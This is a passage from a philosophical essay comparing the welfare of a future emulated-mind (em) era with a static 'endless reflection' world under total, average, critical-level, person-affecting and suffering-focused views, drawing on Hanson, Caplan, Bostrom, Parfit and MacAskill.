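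## Which future has more welfare?

Cohen's bias gives extra weight to whatever already exists. Total utilitarians reject any such bias, so in their sum of welfare the happiness of someone who doesn't exist yet counts as much as anyone else's. If everyone lives at about the same level, the sum is

total welfare = number of minds × years each one experiences × welfare per year

Welfare per year is positive if a life has more good than bad in it, and negative if it has more bad. An em era would score very high on the first two factors, and people disagree mostly about the third.

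### The case for more lives

A participant in an online discussion asked Hanson to compare the em era with life now. He gave the utilitarian case for ems, answering that the em era would add trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and that this sounded good to him.

In the same discussion, he told another participant, who found the prospect repellent, that anyone who thinks lives near subsistence are not worth living must wish that nearly all their own ancestors had never existed. The participant replied that he would rather those lives had been better than that there had been more of them. That is a reasonable wish, but a total utilitarian would welcome either improvement and prefer whichever was larger.

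The number of lives can matter more than their quality because the number has no obvious ceiling. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* cites the philosopher Derek Parfit on this point. We can easily imagine millions of times as many lives, but it is hard to imagine one life that is millions of times more worth living than the best human life.

In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of a book by Bostrom, one participant wanted machines to provide abundance for everybody. Hanson replied that this is possible only if people coordinate to strongly limit population growth, so it would mean abundance for those already alive and the worst possible poverty for those who never get to exist. By this standard, an endless reflection that held the population at ten billion would be extremely harsh.

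Few people judge the future as total utilitarians do. In the *Choices* chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a 2013 study in which Bain and colleagues asked people to evaluate possible societies of 2050. Participants cared mostly about how honest, warm and caring future people would be, and little about population, pleasure, wealth or freedom. Hanson suspects that people use such judgements partly to show that they respect ordinary moral norms.

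### How many years of life?

Suppose a trillion ems run at a thousand times human speed for one calendar year. Together they experience 10^12 × 1,000 = 10^15 years of life. Ten billion people in a static world live 10^10 years in each calendar year, so they need 100,000 calendar years to match the ems. If a year of em life is worth only a tenth as much as a year of human life, the people need 10,000 calendar years.

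| Who lives | For how long | Years of life |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion ems at 1,000 times human speed | one calendar year | 10^15 |
| Ten billion people | 10,000 years | 10^14 |
| Ten billion people | 100,000 years | 10^15 |
| Ten billion people | a billion years | 10^19 |
| Simulated minds throughout the Virgo Supercluster | a billion years | 10^47 |

A static world that lasted a billion years would therefore contain ten thousand times as much life as the year of ems. The last row uses Bostrom's estimate that the supercluster could support about 10^38 human minds at once.

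A trillion ems is a convenient round number that Hanson's figures support only loosely. He predicts groups of about a trillion from a historical pattern in which the total number of people is also similar in every era. The group size and the total can't both follow that pattern, because only about a hundred billion humans have ever lived, fewer than one such group would contain.

The speed of ems also affects the count. An em's running cost is roughly proportional to her speed, so hardware that runs one em a thousand times faster than a human could instead run a thousand ems at human speed and produce the same number of years of life. The total depends on the amount of hardware, however its owners divide it up, so it also makes no difference that most ems would be copies that last for an hour or a day. But if "a trillion ems" means only enough hardware to run a trillion ems at human speed,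 the year contains 10^12 years of life, and the static world catches up in a century.

Growth could raise the em total. An economy that doubled every four weeks for two years would become about 67 million times larger, but ems would run short of energy long before their numbers grew that much. Bostrom's figures imply that one star could power about 10^25 minds running at human speed. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, enough for about 5 × 10^15 of them. A trillion ems running at a thousand times human speed would already need a fifth of that. Hanson doesn't expect ems to look for energy elsewhere during the era, because a journey through space would seem a thousand times longer to them than to us.

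Better hardware could change this. Those 5 × 10^15 minds would use about 40 watts each, roughly twice the power of a human brain, and Hanson expects ems to need much less than a brain. If each em needed only 0.04 watts, two years on an Earth full of ems would contain about as much life as a billion years of the static world. On less generous assumptions, the em era would contain far less life than the static world.

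The static world reaches 10^19 only if it survives for a billion years. If its chance of extinction is 1 in 100,000 each year, it will last 100,000 years on average, and its expected total will be no larger than the total for the single year of ems. To get near 10^19, it needs a yearly risk of about 1 in a billion or less. Hanson thinks an em civilisation would be far better at avoiding extinction than ours, but an endless reflection starts from existential security and could also be very safe.

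These differences are small compared with the total in the last row of the table. An endless reflection rules out that row's future by definition, while the em era might lead to it. If ems had even a one-in-a-billion chance of successors who filled the supercluster with lives as good as ours, the expected total would be 10^38 years. The utilitarian case for the em era therefore depends mostly on what follows it. Hanson acknowledges in *Choices* that people who care mainly about the very distant future should judge the era by its influence on later ages, but says this topic is beyond the scope of his book.

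### Hanson's scores

In June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib (2016) for three ratings on a scale from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). He wanted scores for Earth as it is, for the em era, and for an em era that ended in human extinction within a year. Hanson protested that he had written the book as an expert on facts and that his values shouldn't affect anyone's view of its quality. He then answered, taking the questions to be about the value of the entire future, with 0 as the worst case and 10 as the best:

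- Humans continue without ems or any other AI until they go extinct naturally: 2
- Civilisation reaches the em era: 5
- Civilisation reaches the em era, but biological humans go extinct a year later: 4.9

Hanson explained his score of 5 by saying that a civilisation that reached the em era would have a decent chance of continuing further. This fits the arithmetic, since most of the value lies in what comes after that era. The future he scored at 2 resembles an endless reflection, though a world that deliberately made itself safe might last longer. Five years later he said he preferred the unconstrained em era to an endless reflection, which is consistent with these scores.

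The figure of 4.9 horrified Caplan. He wrote again on Econlib (2016), accusing Hanson of treating imminent human extinction as a minor downside of progress. He was sure Hanson would be horrified to see robots wipe out everyone he knew, and couldn't understand why Hanson felt no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future. In Caplan's view, human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and even an infinite population of ems would not make up for it.

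Hanson replied that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm" if the total value of the future universe is huge, as he thinks it is. He added that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who think a creature must be made of atoms with exactly eight protons to be conscious or to matter morally. Those atoms are oxygen, which makes up most of the human body by weight.

Hanson is right that losing biological humans would be a small loss, and a plain sum of welfare would make it much smaller than 0.1 points. The em era gains three points over a future without AI, so a loss of 0.1 is one-thirtieth of the gain. If the gain represents a one-in-a-million chance of 10^47 years of life, its expected value is 10^41 years, and one-thirtieth of that is about 3 × 10^39. Ten billion humans living for a billion years would add only 10^19. Either Hanson gives biological humans extra weight, or he thinks their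 extinction would harm whatever came afterwards.

But this doesn't remove Caplan's objection, because the order of the scores is shocking even if 0.1 is enormous. Hanson ranks a future in which ems arrive and every biological human soon dies (4.9) above one in which humans never build AI and live on for as long as they naturally would (2). To reject that ranking, Caplan has to deny that the welfare of ems can compensate for the loss of humanity, or doubt that ems would have any welfare.

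One of Caplan's readers, Peter Gerdes, questioned whether humans could go extinct once ems existed. Scanning a brain seems much harder than making artificial sperm and egg cells and assembling a human genome, so ems could bring humans back at any time. This might save the species, but it wouldn't help the ten billion people who had died.

### Would ems have any welfare?

If ems had no conscious experience, most utilitarians would say that they had no welfare, however many there were and however hard they worked. Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson only pretended to avoid this question and based his book on the assumption that ems are as human as we are. His main evidence was that the book gave biological humans little space, which he estimated at about 2%. He said that an author who was really undecided would have given them about half.

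Hanson described these criticisms as complaints about language and emphasis. That is a fair defence of the forecast, because wages, cities and growth depend on what ems do, and an em who felt nothing would do the same work. But his remark about trillions of lives worth living holds only if ems are conscious, and the forecast provides no evidence that they would be.

Gerdes offered a version of the usual argument that ems would be conscious. Nobody objects to artificial arms and legs, so nobody should object to replacing a brain cell with a chip that performs the same function. If surgeons repeated this for every cell, the patient would end up with an artificial brain much like an em's. But Gerdes included producing experience among the functions the chip must perform, and Caplan doubts that a chip can do this. The argument still creates a difficulty for Caplan, because if chips can't support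 experience, the patient's experience must fade at some point during the replacement, even though she goes on talking about it exactly as before.

A utilitarian who is unsure whether ems are conscious can multiply their welfare by the probability that they are. A 10% chance reduces 10^15 years of life to an expected 10^14. It reduces 10^47 to 10^46, which is still far more than any static world could provide. Doubt about consciousness therefore changes the ranking only for someone who is almost certain that ems and all their successors would feel nothing.

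It also gives a utilitarian a reason to wait. The welfare lost in ten thousand years of delay is very small compared with the risk of filling the galaxies with machines that feel nothing. But waiting helps only if people can find the answer, and they might learn more by building a few ems than by debating for centuries.

### Would competition keep ems happy?

Caplan thought that if ems were conscious, their lives would be "hard, if not hellish". Hanson disagreed, arguing in the reading group's discussion that having a low wage is nothing like being a slave. He said ems would be poor only in that they had to work many hours to survive, and that we would find their surroundings luxurious.

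One participant answered that luxury can add only so much pleasure. Another thought that ems who cared about their surroundings would lose out to ems who thought only about their jobs. Hanson agreed that the surroundings mustn't distract anyone from work, but saw no reason why luxury would be distracting.

Hanson also expects that ems would usually have a right to suicide. If they chose not to use it, that would be some evidence that their lives were worth living, but weak evidence, because people also stay alive out of duty or fear of death. Employers would copy the ems least likely to quit, and a copy made for an hour's task would have hardly any time to consider whether to go on living.

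In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that we may be able to infer very little about how ems would feel from their working conditions. Surveys suggest that most people today are fairly happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but employers could adjust an em's mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. They would choose whichever mood brought the highest return, so the welfare of ems would depend on which moods are most productive.

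If people in most times and occupations have been moderately happy, perhaps happiness helps people function, and it might help ems too. Bostrom doesn't trust this inference, because moods that helped hunter-gatherers may be useless to modified ems in a virtual office. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly as a signal that someone was healthy, well liked and confident of the future, which made them more popular. If so, evolution made humans happier than their work required, and ems would stay happy only if cheerfulness still worked as a signal.

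Bostrom had made a broader version of this argument in a 2004 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*. He suggested that humour, art, play and much else that makes life worth living may have evolved as displays of fitness that take time and energy. If people found easier ways to prove their abilities, those who gave up such displays could outcompete everyone else. He thought the only remedy might be global coordination to change which traits succeed, which would require the sort of world power that Hanson fears.

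In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how unpleasant the most productive mood might be. Joyful workers might waste energy or have creative ideas that their employers didn't want, so the best attitude for most jobs might be a sullen or anxious determination to avoid mistakes. He imagines a worker on a steep treadmill, in pain, whose next break is more than 49 years away, when she will die. He claims only that we can't rule this out. He also can't rule out that the most productive mood is "joyful eagerness", in which case the em era could be a kind of paradise.

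Hanson's forecast gives some reason to expect the better outcome. Because ems can be tweaked only in limited ways, employers mostly have to choose among real human personalities. He expects the most productive ems to be agreeable, extraverted and not neurotic. Most would have lived at least fifty subjective years, and he expects them to be calmer and more trusting than younger people. His argument to Alexander that employers would keep useful human traits also supports the better outcome. But he predicts that stronger competition would lead to more punishment at work.

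This is a reasonable answer for the em era, but Bostrom's worst fears concern the period after it. Competition might keep modifying ems, or replace them with other kinds of AI, until the workers' minds were no longer much like human ones. Pleasure and pain might then disappear because some other system motivated workers better. The workers might not even be conscious. Alexander, who already expected competition to strip away love, art and family, wrote on Slate Star Codex that Bostrom seemed to go one step further than he did. Hanson's reassurances are about the em era, which matters least to a total utilitarian because almost all the welfare at stake lies in later ages.

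The choice between an unconstrained em era and an endless reflection therefore depends mainly on whether average welfare in those later ages would be above zero. Suppose the supercluster is equally likely to contain 10^47 years worth +1 each and 10^47 years worth −1 each. The two possibilities cancel out, so the static world is better because of its 10^19 good years. But if happiness were even very slightly more likely than misery, or the reverse, that difference would outweigh anything that happened in the static world. Happiness seems more likely, because many people want others to be happy and very few want misery for its own sake, though nothing in Hanson's forecast guarantees it.

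Bostrom concludes that it would be valuable for somebody to be able to intervene if the em economy became a dystopia, and for ems to have some means of escape, even if only through death. This would take some regulation, which an unconstrained em era would by definition mostly lack.

### Why a utilitarian may still want to reflect

A future can contain enormous happiness and still have only a small fraction of the value it could have had. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that this is likely unless people deliberately aim for the best outcomes. They call a future a "eutopia" if it has at least 90% of the value of the best future humanity could realistically achieve, and "mostly great" if it has at least 50%.

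They define these percentages by gambles, with extinction counting as 0 and the best feasible future as 1. A future is worth less than 0.5 if a fifty-fifty gamble between the best future and extinction would be better. This is a demanding standard. In their example of a "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people at a time live in our solar system, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, with no war and hardly any suffering. Most people would think it absurd to give up such a world for that gamble.

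A total utilitarian should prefer a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of the common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. On this view, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value, and a society in one solar system would achieve far less. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this preference can seem fanatical.

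People would have to use the galaxies in the right way, as well as use all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the best uses of matter and energy probably produce far more value per unit than almost any others, just as a few cities are far larger than the rest. The best use might be a planet that flourishes for ages, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Whichever it is, a total utilitarian would want as many copies of it as possible, and would think that almost any other plan lost most of the value.

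Moorhouse and MacAskill's direct evidence for this is weak. They cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky, who said something similar about the moments before his epileptic fits. They admit that both men were probably exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which over half the respondents said that their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense. These comparisons rely on memory and concern human brains, so we can learn little from them about the range of experience that engineered minds could have. Their argument from uncertainty is better. Even if we only suspect that some uses of resources are thousands of times better than others, our best guess must give that possibility a lot of weight.

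They also offer a simple model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, such as how happy its people are and how varied their lives are. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average value of the future is only 0.5^5, or about 0.03. Three futures in four are worth less than about 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48.

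*Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* objects that the model cannot represent futures worse than extinction, which would be easy to produce. This is a serious omission, especially given Bostrom's treadmill. If some factors could be negative, the average would be even lower and steering would matter even more. People would need to steer away from misery as well as toward the best futures.

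A future can achieve only a small fraction of the possible value without being bleak. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one contributor warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one can sound barren, even though our own world with all its pain removed might also achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Many ems could lead good lives in a future that a total utilitarian would consider almost a complete failure.

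An unguided em civilisation might do well on scale, because groups that multiply and expand would probably end up using most of the resources within reach. But they would use them for whatever helped them compete, and this would produce the most welfare only by coincidence. Several of the errors that Moorhouse and MacAskill list concern digital minds. Society might treat them as property, like any other software, and make them far less happy than they could be, even if they didn't suffer. It might also be wrong about what welfare is. If only conscious experience matters, a civilisation of ambitious, accomplished ems could be wasting resources that would have supported much more bliss. But if knowledge, friendship and achievement matter too, a universe of blissful machines could be nearly worthless.

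A long reflection could help people find out which of these views is right before anyone settled the galaxies. A total utilitarian would lose very little from the delay, as Bostrom showed in his work on astronomical waste. But reflection might lead people away from total utilitarianism. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that most people don't find it intuitive that a larger population would be better. They also describe environmentalist and suffering-focused views on which most of the universe should be left as a permanent nature reserve. If humanity reflected for 10,000 years and then chose a small, contented population on Earth, a total utilitarian would lose almost as much as if the reflection had never ended.

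Invented numbers can illustrate how these considerations balance. Suppose an unguided em civilisation would eventually use 90% of the available resources, but with an efficiency of only 1%, meaning that each unit produces 1% of the best possible welfare. It would achieve 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of the possible value. Suppose also that a civilisation deliberately aiming at welfare would use 90% of the resources at 90% efficiency, achieving 0.81. If any other result of the reflection is worth roughly nothing, the reflection is the better choice whenever the chance that it ends, and ends with people aiming at welfare, is above 0.009 / 0.81, or about 1.1%. If the em civilisation's efficiency were 30% instead of 1%, the chance would have to be above 33%.

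A utilitarian who accepts *No Easy Eutopia* should therefore tolerate a very large risk that the reflection gets stuck. A utilitarian who thinks that productive minds are usually happy, and that the happiest possible minds wouldn't be much happier, has far less reason to take that risk. An endless reflection would use a tiny fraction of the available resources, so it is a poor choice for both unless they expect later ages to contain more misery than happiness.

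Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves see dangers in trying too hard to avoid moral mistakes. A society could become so meddling and risk-averse that it lost the freedom and openness that moral progress depends on. Hanson has a similar fear. This danger affects the calculation directly, because such a society would be less likely to finish reflecting or to reach a good answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim that people who aimed at what is good would fail to achieve it. Their essay belongs to the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), which includes a sequel on whether people would come to aim at what is good, or could achieve most of it through compromise.

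## Do other views about populations and suffering change the ranking?

In an argument on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, Hanson inferred from Stuart Armstrong's dislike of the em era that Armstrong must think most human and animal lives in history were not worth living. Armstrong, a mathematician, told him that he wished past lives had been better, not more numerous.

The inference doesn't hold. Armstrong could think that a medieval peasant had a life worth living and still prefer a history with half as many peasants who lived twice as well. Total utilitarians think that adding a life makes the world better whenever that life is good for the person who lives it, but many other people disagree.

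Hanson also suspected that Armstrong wanted to stop change so that people like himself would stay in charge. Armstrong answered that he would happily accept a world without mathematicians, men, academics or white people, or without himself or any copy of him, to avoid the Malthusian future. He objected to a world with little individual choice, a lot of death and possibly much pain. But if he would give up so much to prevent lives near subsistence, he needs to explain why he doesn't also regret his ancestors' lives. Someone in the thread suggested that a moral theory needs to be consistent only about the future, because nobody can choose the past. This excuses Armstrong from judging his ancestors, but he still has to say whether adding trillions of lives like theirs would be good.

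Another participant, a translator, couldn't tell whether the good in their life so far had outweighed the bad, and saw no reason for anyone to create a second person to live the same life. The translator still had a spouse, a cat and a holiday to look forward to. A life can be worth continuing without being clearly worth starting, so an em's wish to stay alive doesn't settle whether anyone should have made her.

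### How closely does the em era resemble Parfit's world Z?

Adding up welfare leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. In his original formulation, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members had lives barely worth living. Philosophers call the smaller population A and the larger one Z. Parfit compared Z to a heap of milk bottles with one drop in each. A big enough heap can hold more milk than a few full bottles.

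An endless reflection with ten billion comfortable people looks like A, and an em era with a trillion workers on subsistence wages looks like Z. But wages don't measure how well ems' lives go. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016), Hanson adds exhaustion, grime, hard labour and sudden unexpected death to the list of things poor ems need not suffer. Caplan thinks this greatly overstates their quality of life. He also finds no comfort in such poverty being historically normal, since no middle-class parents would feel better about a child's future poverty on hearing that nearly every animal had shared it. He is right that poverty isn't good just because it is normal, but this doesn't answer the claim that em poverty would lack most of what makes poverty hurt.

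*Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Parfit 2016) distinguished three ways everyone in Z might have so little welfare, and each fits a different kind of em.

In "Short-Lived Z", people live for only one happy day or one ecstatic hour. Parfit thought such lives were too brief to be good but not "barely worth living". He found the conclusion much less repugnant in this case because some of the best things in life would survive. An em copied for a day's interesting work might have a life like this.

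In "Roller-Coaster Z", people enjoy everything the people of A enjoy, but also suffer so much that the good barely outweighs the bad. An em with a brilliant career, close friends and a brutal employer would fit this description.

Lives in Parfit's "Drab Z" contain nothing bad and very little good. He first imagined a life of muzak and potatoes, but later decided that people like us wouldn't fit, because some political prisoners have lived fairly well in solitary confinement by composing poems or thinking about intellectual problems. Drab Z therefore needs much simpler minds than ours. Early ems would have human minds, so Drab Z describes the heavily modified workers whom Alexander and Bostrom fear, not the ems in Hanson's forecast.

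Competition could still lead from one to the other. Suppose each adjustment makes ems slightly less happy but much cheaper to run, so there are many more of them. If every step is an improvement, and "better than" carries over from step to step, then even a drab last world is better than the first. Parfit answered that many of the steps are not improvements. Neighbouring worlds may be only "imprecisely equally good", in the way that a career as a writer may be neither better nor worse than one as a doctor. A long series of steps can then end in a much worse world even though no single step makes things worse. He distrusted arguments that hide the combined effect of many small changes, and compared such changes to the many small acts that together overheat the atmosphere.

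Parfit concluded that enough people with excellent lives could be better than any number of people whose lives lacked the best things, such as art, science, deep love and bringing up children well. By that standard, the early em era would do fairly well on science and friendship and badly on bringing up children. The ems' successors might have none of these things, in which case their numbers could not make up for the lack.

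In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues, including Ord and MacAskill, agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. Some of them argue that people misjudge the conclusion because they can't grasp very large numbers, tend to imagine themselves among the well-off population, and take "barely worth living" to describe a bad life when by definition it is good. These mistakes are also easy to make about ems.

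### One small case

A small example with invented numbers shows how the ranking changes. Each life gets a score for its lifetime welfare, and a life that contains as much bad as good scores zero.

- In the static world there are ten humans. Nine have lives worth 50 and one has a life worth −50.
- In the em future there are the same ten humans, now richer, with lives worth 60 each. There are also 990 ems, of whom 890 have lives worth 10 and 100 have lives worth −10.

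| How to score a future | Static world | Em future | Which is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 400 | 8,500 | Em future |
| Average welfare | 40 | 8.5 | Static world |
| Total above a critical level of 20 | 200 | −11,500 | Static world |
| Welfare of the ten humans only | 400 | 600 | Em future |
| The ten humans, plus any ems with bad lives | 400 | −400 | Static world |
| Suffering only | −50 | −1,000 | Static world |

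### Average utilitarianism

Average utilitarians want the highest welfare per life, so they prefer the static world by a wide margin. The LessWrong post *For The People Who Are Still Alive* expresses a similar attitude towards copies, as its author doesn't care about having more future selves but wants as many as possible of those who exist to be happy. The author asks whether, if one baby in a thousand is born somewhere unhappy, happy regions should have ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life. This would reduce the unhappy share from about 0.1% to 0.01%, but it would also reduce average welfare by about nine-tenths.

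Ranking populations by their average welfare also has strange implications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one person with a slightly better life would be better than any larger population of very good lives. Worse, a world where millions of people live in constant torture would be better than a world with one person whose torture is very slightly more severe.

The preference for the static world is also less secure than the table suggests. Some of Zuber and colleagues note that the average changes if it includes people who have already died. Suppose that 100 past people had lives worth 5 on average. If we count in billions, this gives roughly the real number of past humans, ten billion people in the static world and a trillion ems. The average across everyone who ever lived is then about 8.2 in both futures. With more past people at that level, the em future has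 the higher average, because ems' lives are better than history's average. Hanson's appeal to our poor ancestors works better here than it did against Armstrong.

But a static world's average rises the longer it lasts. After 100 generations of ten people, it would be about 37, even with the 100 ancestors included. The ems' successors would need far better lives than the ems to match that.

Copies that exist for only a day further complicate the average. If they count as separate lives, their lifetime scores are tiny, however much they enjoy the day. Adding a thousand of them to the em future would halve its average to about 4.25. If we average over hours of experience instead, they make almost no difference. And if a copy is one day in the longer life of the original, as most ems would think, then when the copy is deleted, the original loses a day's memories and no short life is added to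 the average.

### Critical-level views

On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some positive threshold. In the simplest version, we subtract the threshold from each life's score and add up the results. With a threshold of 20, a human at 60 adds 40 and an em at 10 subtracts 10. The em future ranks above the static world only if the threshold is below about 8.2.

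The main difficulty is deciding where to put the threshold. It has to be high enough to avoid something like the repugnant conclusion, yet low enough not to count clearly good lives as a loss. The philosopher John Broome supposes that lives at the threshold would be "reasonably good". If that is true, a huge population with lives just above it isn't very repugnant, and neither is an em era in which most workers are reasonably content.

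Subtracting for lives that are worth living leads to a harsher result, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion. The 890 moderately happy ems count for −8,900 in total. A hundred people with lives worth −50 would count for −70 each, or −7,000 in total, so on this view it would be better to create these miserable people than the moderately happy ems. Parfit thought the name unfair, since people who hold this view would regret the misery, but he couldn't see how the view could be true.

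A neutral version assigns zero value to lives between 0 and the threshold, including those of the 890 happy ems. The static world then wins by 220 to −600 because the 100 unhappy ems still count. This version implies that it makes no difference whether the happy ems have lives worth 19 or 1, an implication Parfit called callous.

A one-day copy would fall far below any threshold for a whole life. In the version that subtracts, creating her makes the world worse by almost 20 points, even if her day is lovely. Once she exists, each further good day reduces the loss, so keeping her is better than deleting her. In the neutral version, neither creating nor deleting her matters unless she would have lived long enough to pass the threshold or would have suffered.

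### Person-affecting views

People who hold person-affecting views think one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The Oxford Uehiro Centre quotes their slogan that what matters is "making people happy, not making happy people". On the strictest version, only the ten humans count in the small case. They gain an average of 20 points each from the em economy, so the em future is better. Hanson's trillions of lives worth living don't affect this result. It depends only on whether humans keep their property and their lives, and it would reverse if ems took both.

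The strictest version also gives no weight to the ems' misery. If all 990 had lives worth −10,000, the em future would still win because the humans were richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that tiny gains to people who will exist anyway could outweigh enormous losses to people who exist in only one of the outcomes. Most people would therefore count a miserable new life as bad, even if a happy one is not a benefit. With that change, the em future scores 600 − 1,000 = −400, and the static world wins.

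Strict person-affecting views have a further problem over long periods. Suppose a woman who is ill can wait a few months to conceive and so have a healthy child instead of one with a disability. Waiting isn't better for the child she would have had now, because a different child would be born. Similarly, the choice between the two futures would change who meets whom and when, so after a few generations the two futures would have no people in common. On a strict person-affecting view, those distant generations are equally good or impossible to compare, however much happier one of them is, so the ranking would depend only on the next century or so.

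If only people who exist whatever we choose count, a copy's happiness is no reason to create her. When an employer plans in the morning to make a copy and delete her that evening, the plan can therefore look harmless. But by evening she exists, so deleting her can harm her by taking away days she would have enjoyed, and carrying out the last step of the plan looks like killing someone.

### Suffering-focused views

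Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing misery than to creating happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the static world scores 450 − 500 = −50 and the em future scores 9,500 − 10,000 = −500. The em future ranks higher only if the weight on suffering is below about 9.5. If only suffering counts, the static world ranks higher because it has 50 units of suffering and the em future has 1,000.

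An empty world scores zero on either measure, which is better than both futures. The philosopher Christoph Fehige accepts something close to this conclusion. He holds that a frustrated preference is bad and a satisfied one has no positive value, so a person who gets everything they want is no better off than someone who never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nearly everyone has at least one frustrated wish, which would make nearly every wonderful life worse than no life. Fehige's view also implies that a century with one disappointment is worse than one year with none. Less extreme views, which give suffering a high but finite weight, avoid these results, but they can still favour an empty world if the alternative contains enough misery.

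If only felt suffering matters, deleting a copy painlessly does her no harm and may spare her bad days, though any fear she felt beforehand would count as a harm. If frustrated preferences matter, deleting a copy is bad only if she wants to live. Employers could then reduce the harm by copying only people who don't mind being deleted, which seems too easy a solution.

Copying would also let someone who stole an em's file torture a thousand copies of her for the price of the hardware. On a view that gives suffering great weight, a few such crimes could make the em era worse than the present, even if nearly all ems were content. An unconstrained era would have few rules against such crimes. On this view, rules that protected minds running on private hardware would therefore matter more than rules about wages or hours.

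### How much risk is acceptable?

The small case leaves out the uncertainty about what comes after the em era. Suppose that free change leads to a good future worth *G* with probability *p*, and otherwise to a bad one worth *B*. A static future is worth *S*, with *G* greater than *S* and *S* greater than *B*. Free change has the higher expected value if

*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × *B* > *S*

which rearranges to

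*p* > (*S* − *B*) / (*G* − *B*)

Let the good future be worth 100 and the static one 1.

| Value of the bad future | Chance of a good future needed to prefer free change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| −100 | 50.5% |
| −1,000 | 91% |

If the worst that can happen is an empty universe, almost any chance of a good future justifies letting values change freely. If the bad future is as bad as the good one is good, the odds of the good one need to be slightly better than even. If the bad future is ten times worse than that, free change needs to be very likely to go well.

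Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. Suppose both expect free change to succeed 70% of the time, and both predict the same lives in the bad future. One counts happiness and suffering equally and values that future at −100. Her expected value for free change is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, far above the static world's 1. The other gives suffering ten times the weight and values the bad future at −1,000. His expected value is 70 − 300 = −230, so he prefers the static world. More evidence about em wages or brain scanning wouldn't make them agree unless it moved their estimate of success above 91% or below 50.5%.

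People who reject total utilitarianism may also need different values for the good and static futures. For an average utilitarian, trillions of extra people don't make the good future any better. If average welfare is 60 in the good future, 40 in the static one and 5 in the bad one, free change needs about a 64% chance of leading to the good future to match the static one, even though happiness outweighs misery in all three futures. Someone who cares only about people alive now would care little about what happens to the galaxies but a great deal about the chance that ems will seize human property.

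Hanson allows for this kind of disagreement. If readers study their em descendants in detail and still want to disown them, he writes in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

### Suffering in a static world

The formula makes the static world look safe only because that world's value was set slightly above zero, but a stable world can also be miserable. In the small case, one person in ten has a life worth −50. Each generation of the static world adds the same amount of suffering, so after 20 generations the total matches that of the em future, and it would keep growing if the reflection never ended.

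Some of this suffering would come from the rules themselves. A government that postponed redesigning human biology would also postpone any large reduction in chronic pain or severe depression that depended on it. If people decided to leave nature as it was, wild animals would go on starving and being eaten. Anyone who thinks that most animal lives contain more bad than good, as Hanson suspected Armstrong did, would have to count this as a very large harm of waiting.

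Views on which extra happy lives have diminishing value make the problem worse. Suppose happiness can never contribute more than 10,000 points to the value of history, however many happy people there are, while each miserable life counts in full. In the static world, misery subtracts 50 points every generation, so after 200 generations it has cancelled the most that happiness could ever contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example, in which a population of a million very happy people and one unhappy person looks good, but enough copies of it would add up to a bad population.

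A suffering-focused person might therefore prefer free change if it offered a real chance of ending suffering. Suppose a future without suffering is worth 0, a terrible future −1,000, and the static world −50. The static world is better unless free change has more than a 95% chance of ending suffering. If the static world lasts so long that its value falls to −500, the required chance drops to 50%. This assumes that the terrible future stays at −1,000. But a galaxy of miserable minds could last as long as the static world and have vastly more inhabitants, which would keep the required chance high.

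A reflection that ended might do better than either, since people could learn how to prevent suffering before they settled other stars, but they would also have to want to prevent it. Oswald-Drummond (2023) argues that keeping options open fails to help when it is most needed. A society that cares about suffering may use the extra time well, but it was already less likely to create a terrible future. A cruel or indifferent society could still create one after waiting 10,000 years.

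## Whose values should do the judging?

A total utilitarian, a parent who hopes for grandchildren and someone who wants above all to prevent suffering could accept the same forecast of both futures and still rank them differently. To settle the dispute, they would have to decide whose values count. There are four main candidates.

| Standard | A future is good if | What follows for the two futures |
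|---|---|---|
| Present values | people now, as they are, would want it | Most people would probably prefer the endless reflection, which keeps bodies, children and free time |
| Residents' values | the people who live in it approve of it | Ems would approve of the em era, and people in a static world would approve of theirs |
| Idealised values | people now would want it after learning more and thinking longer under good conditions | Nobody knows yet, and people might not all reach the same answer |
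| Moral truth | it is good whatever anyone thinks of it | Nobody knows yet, and the answer might appal everyone |

### Present values have a date

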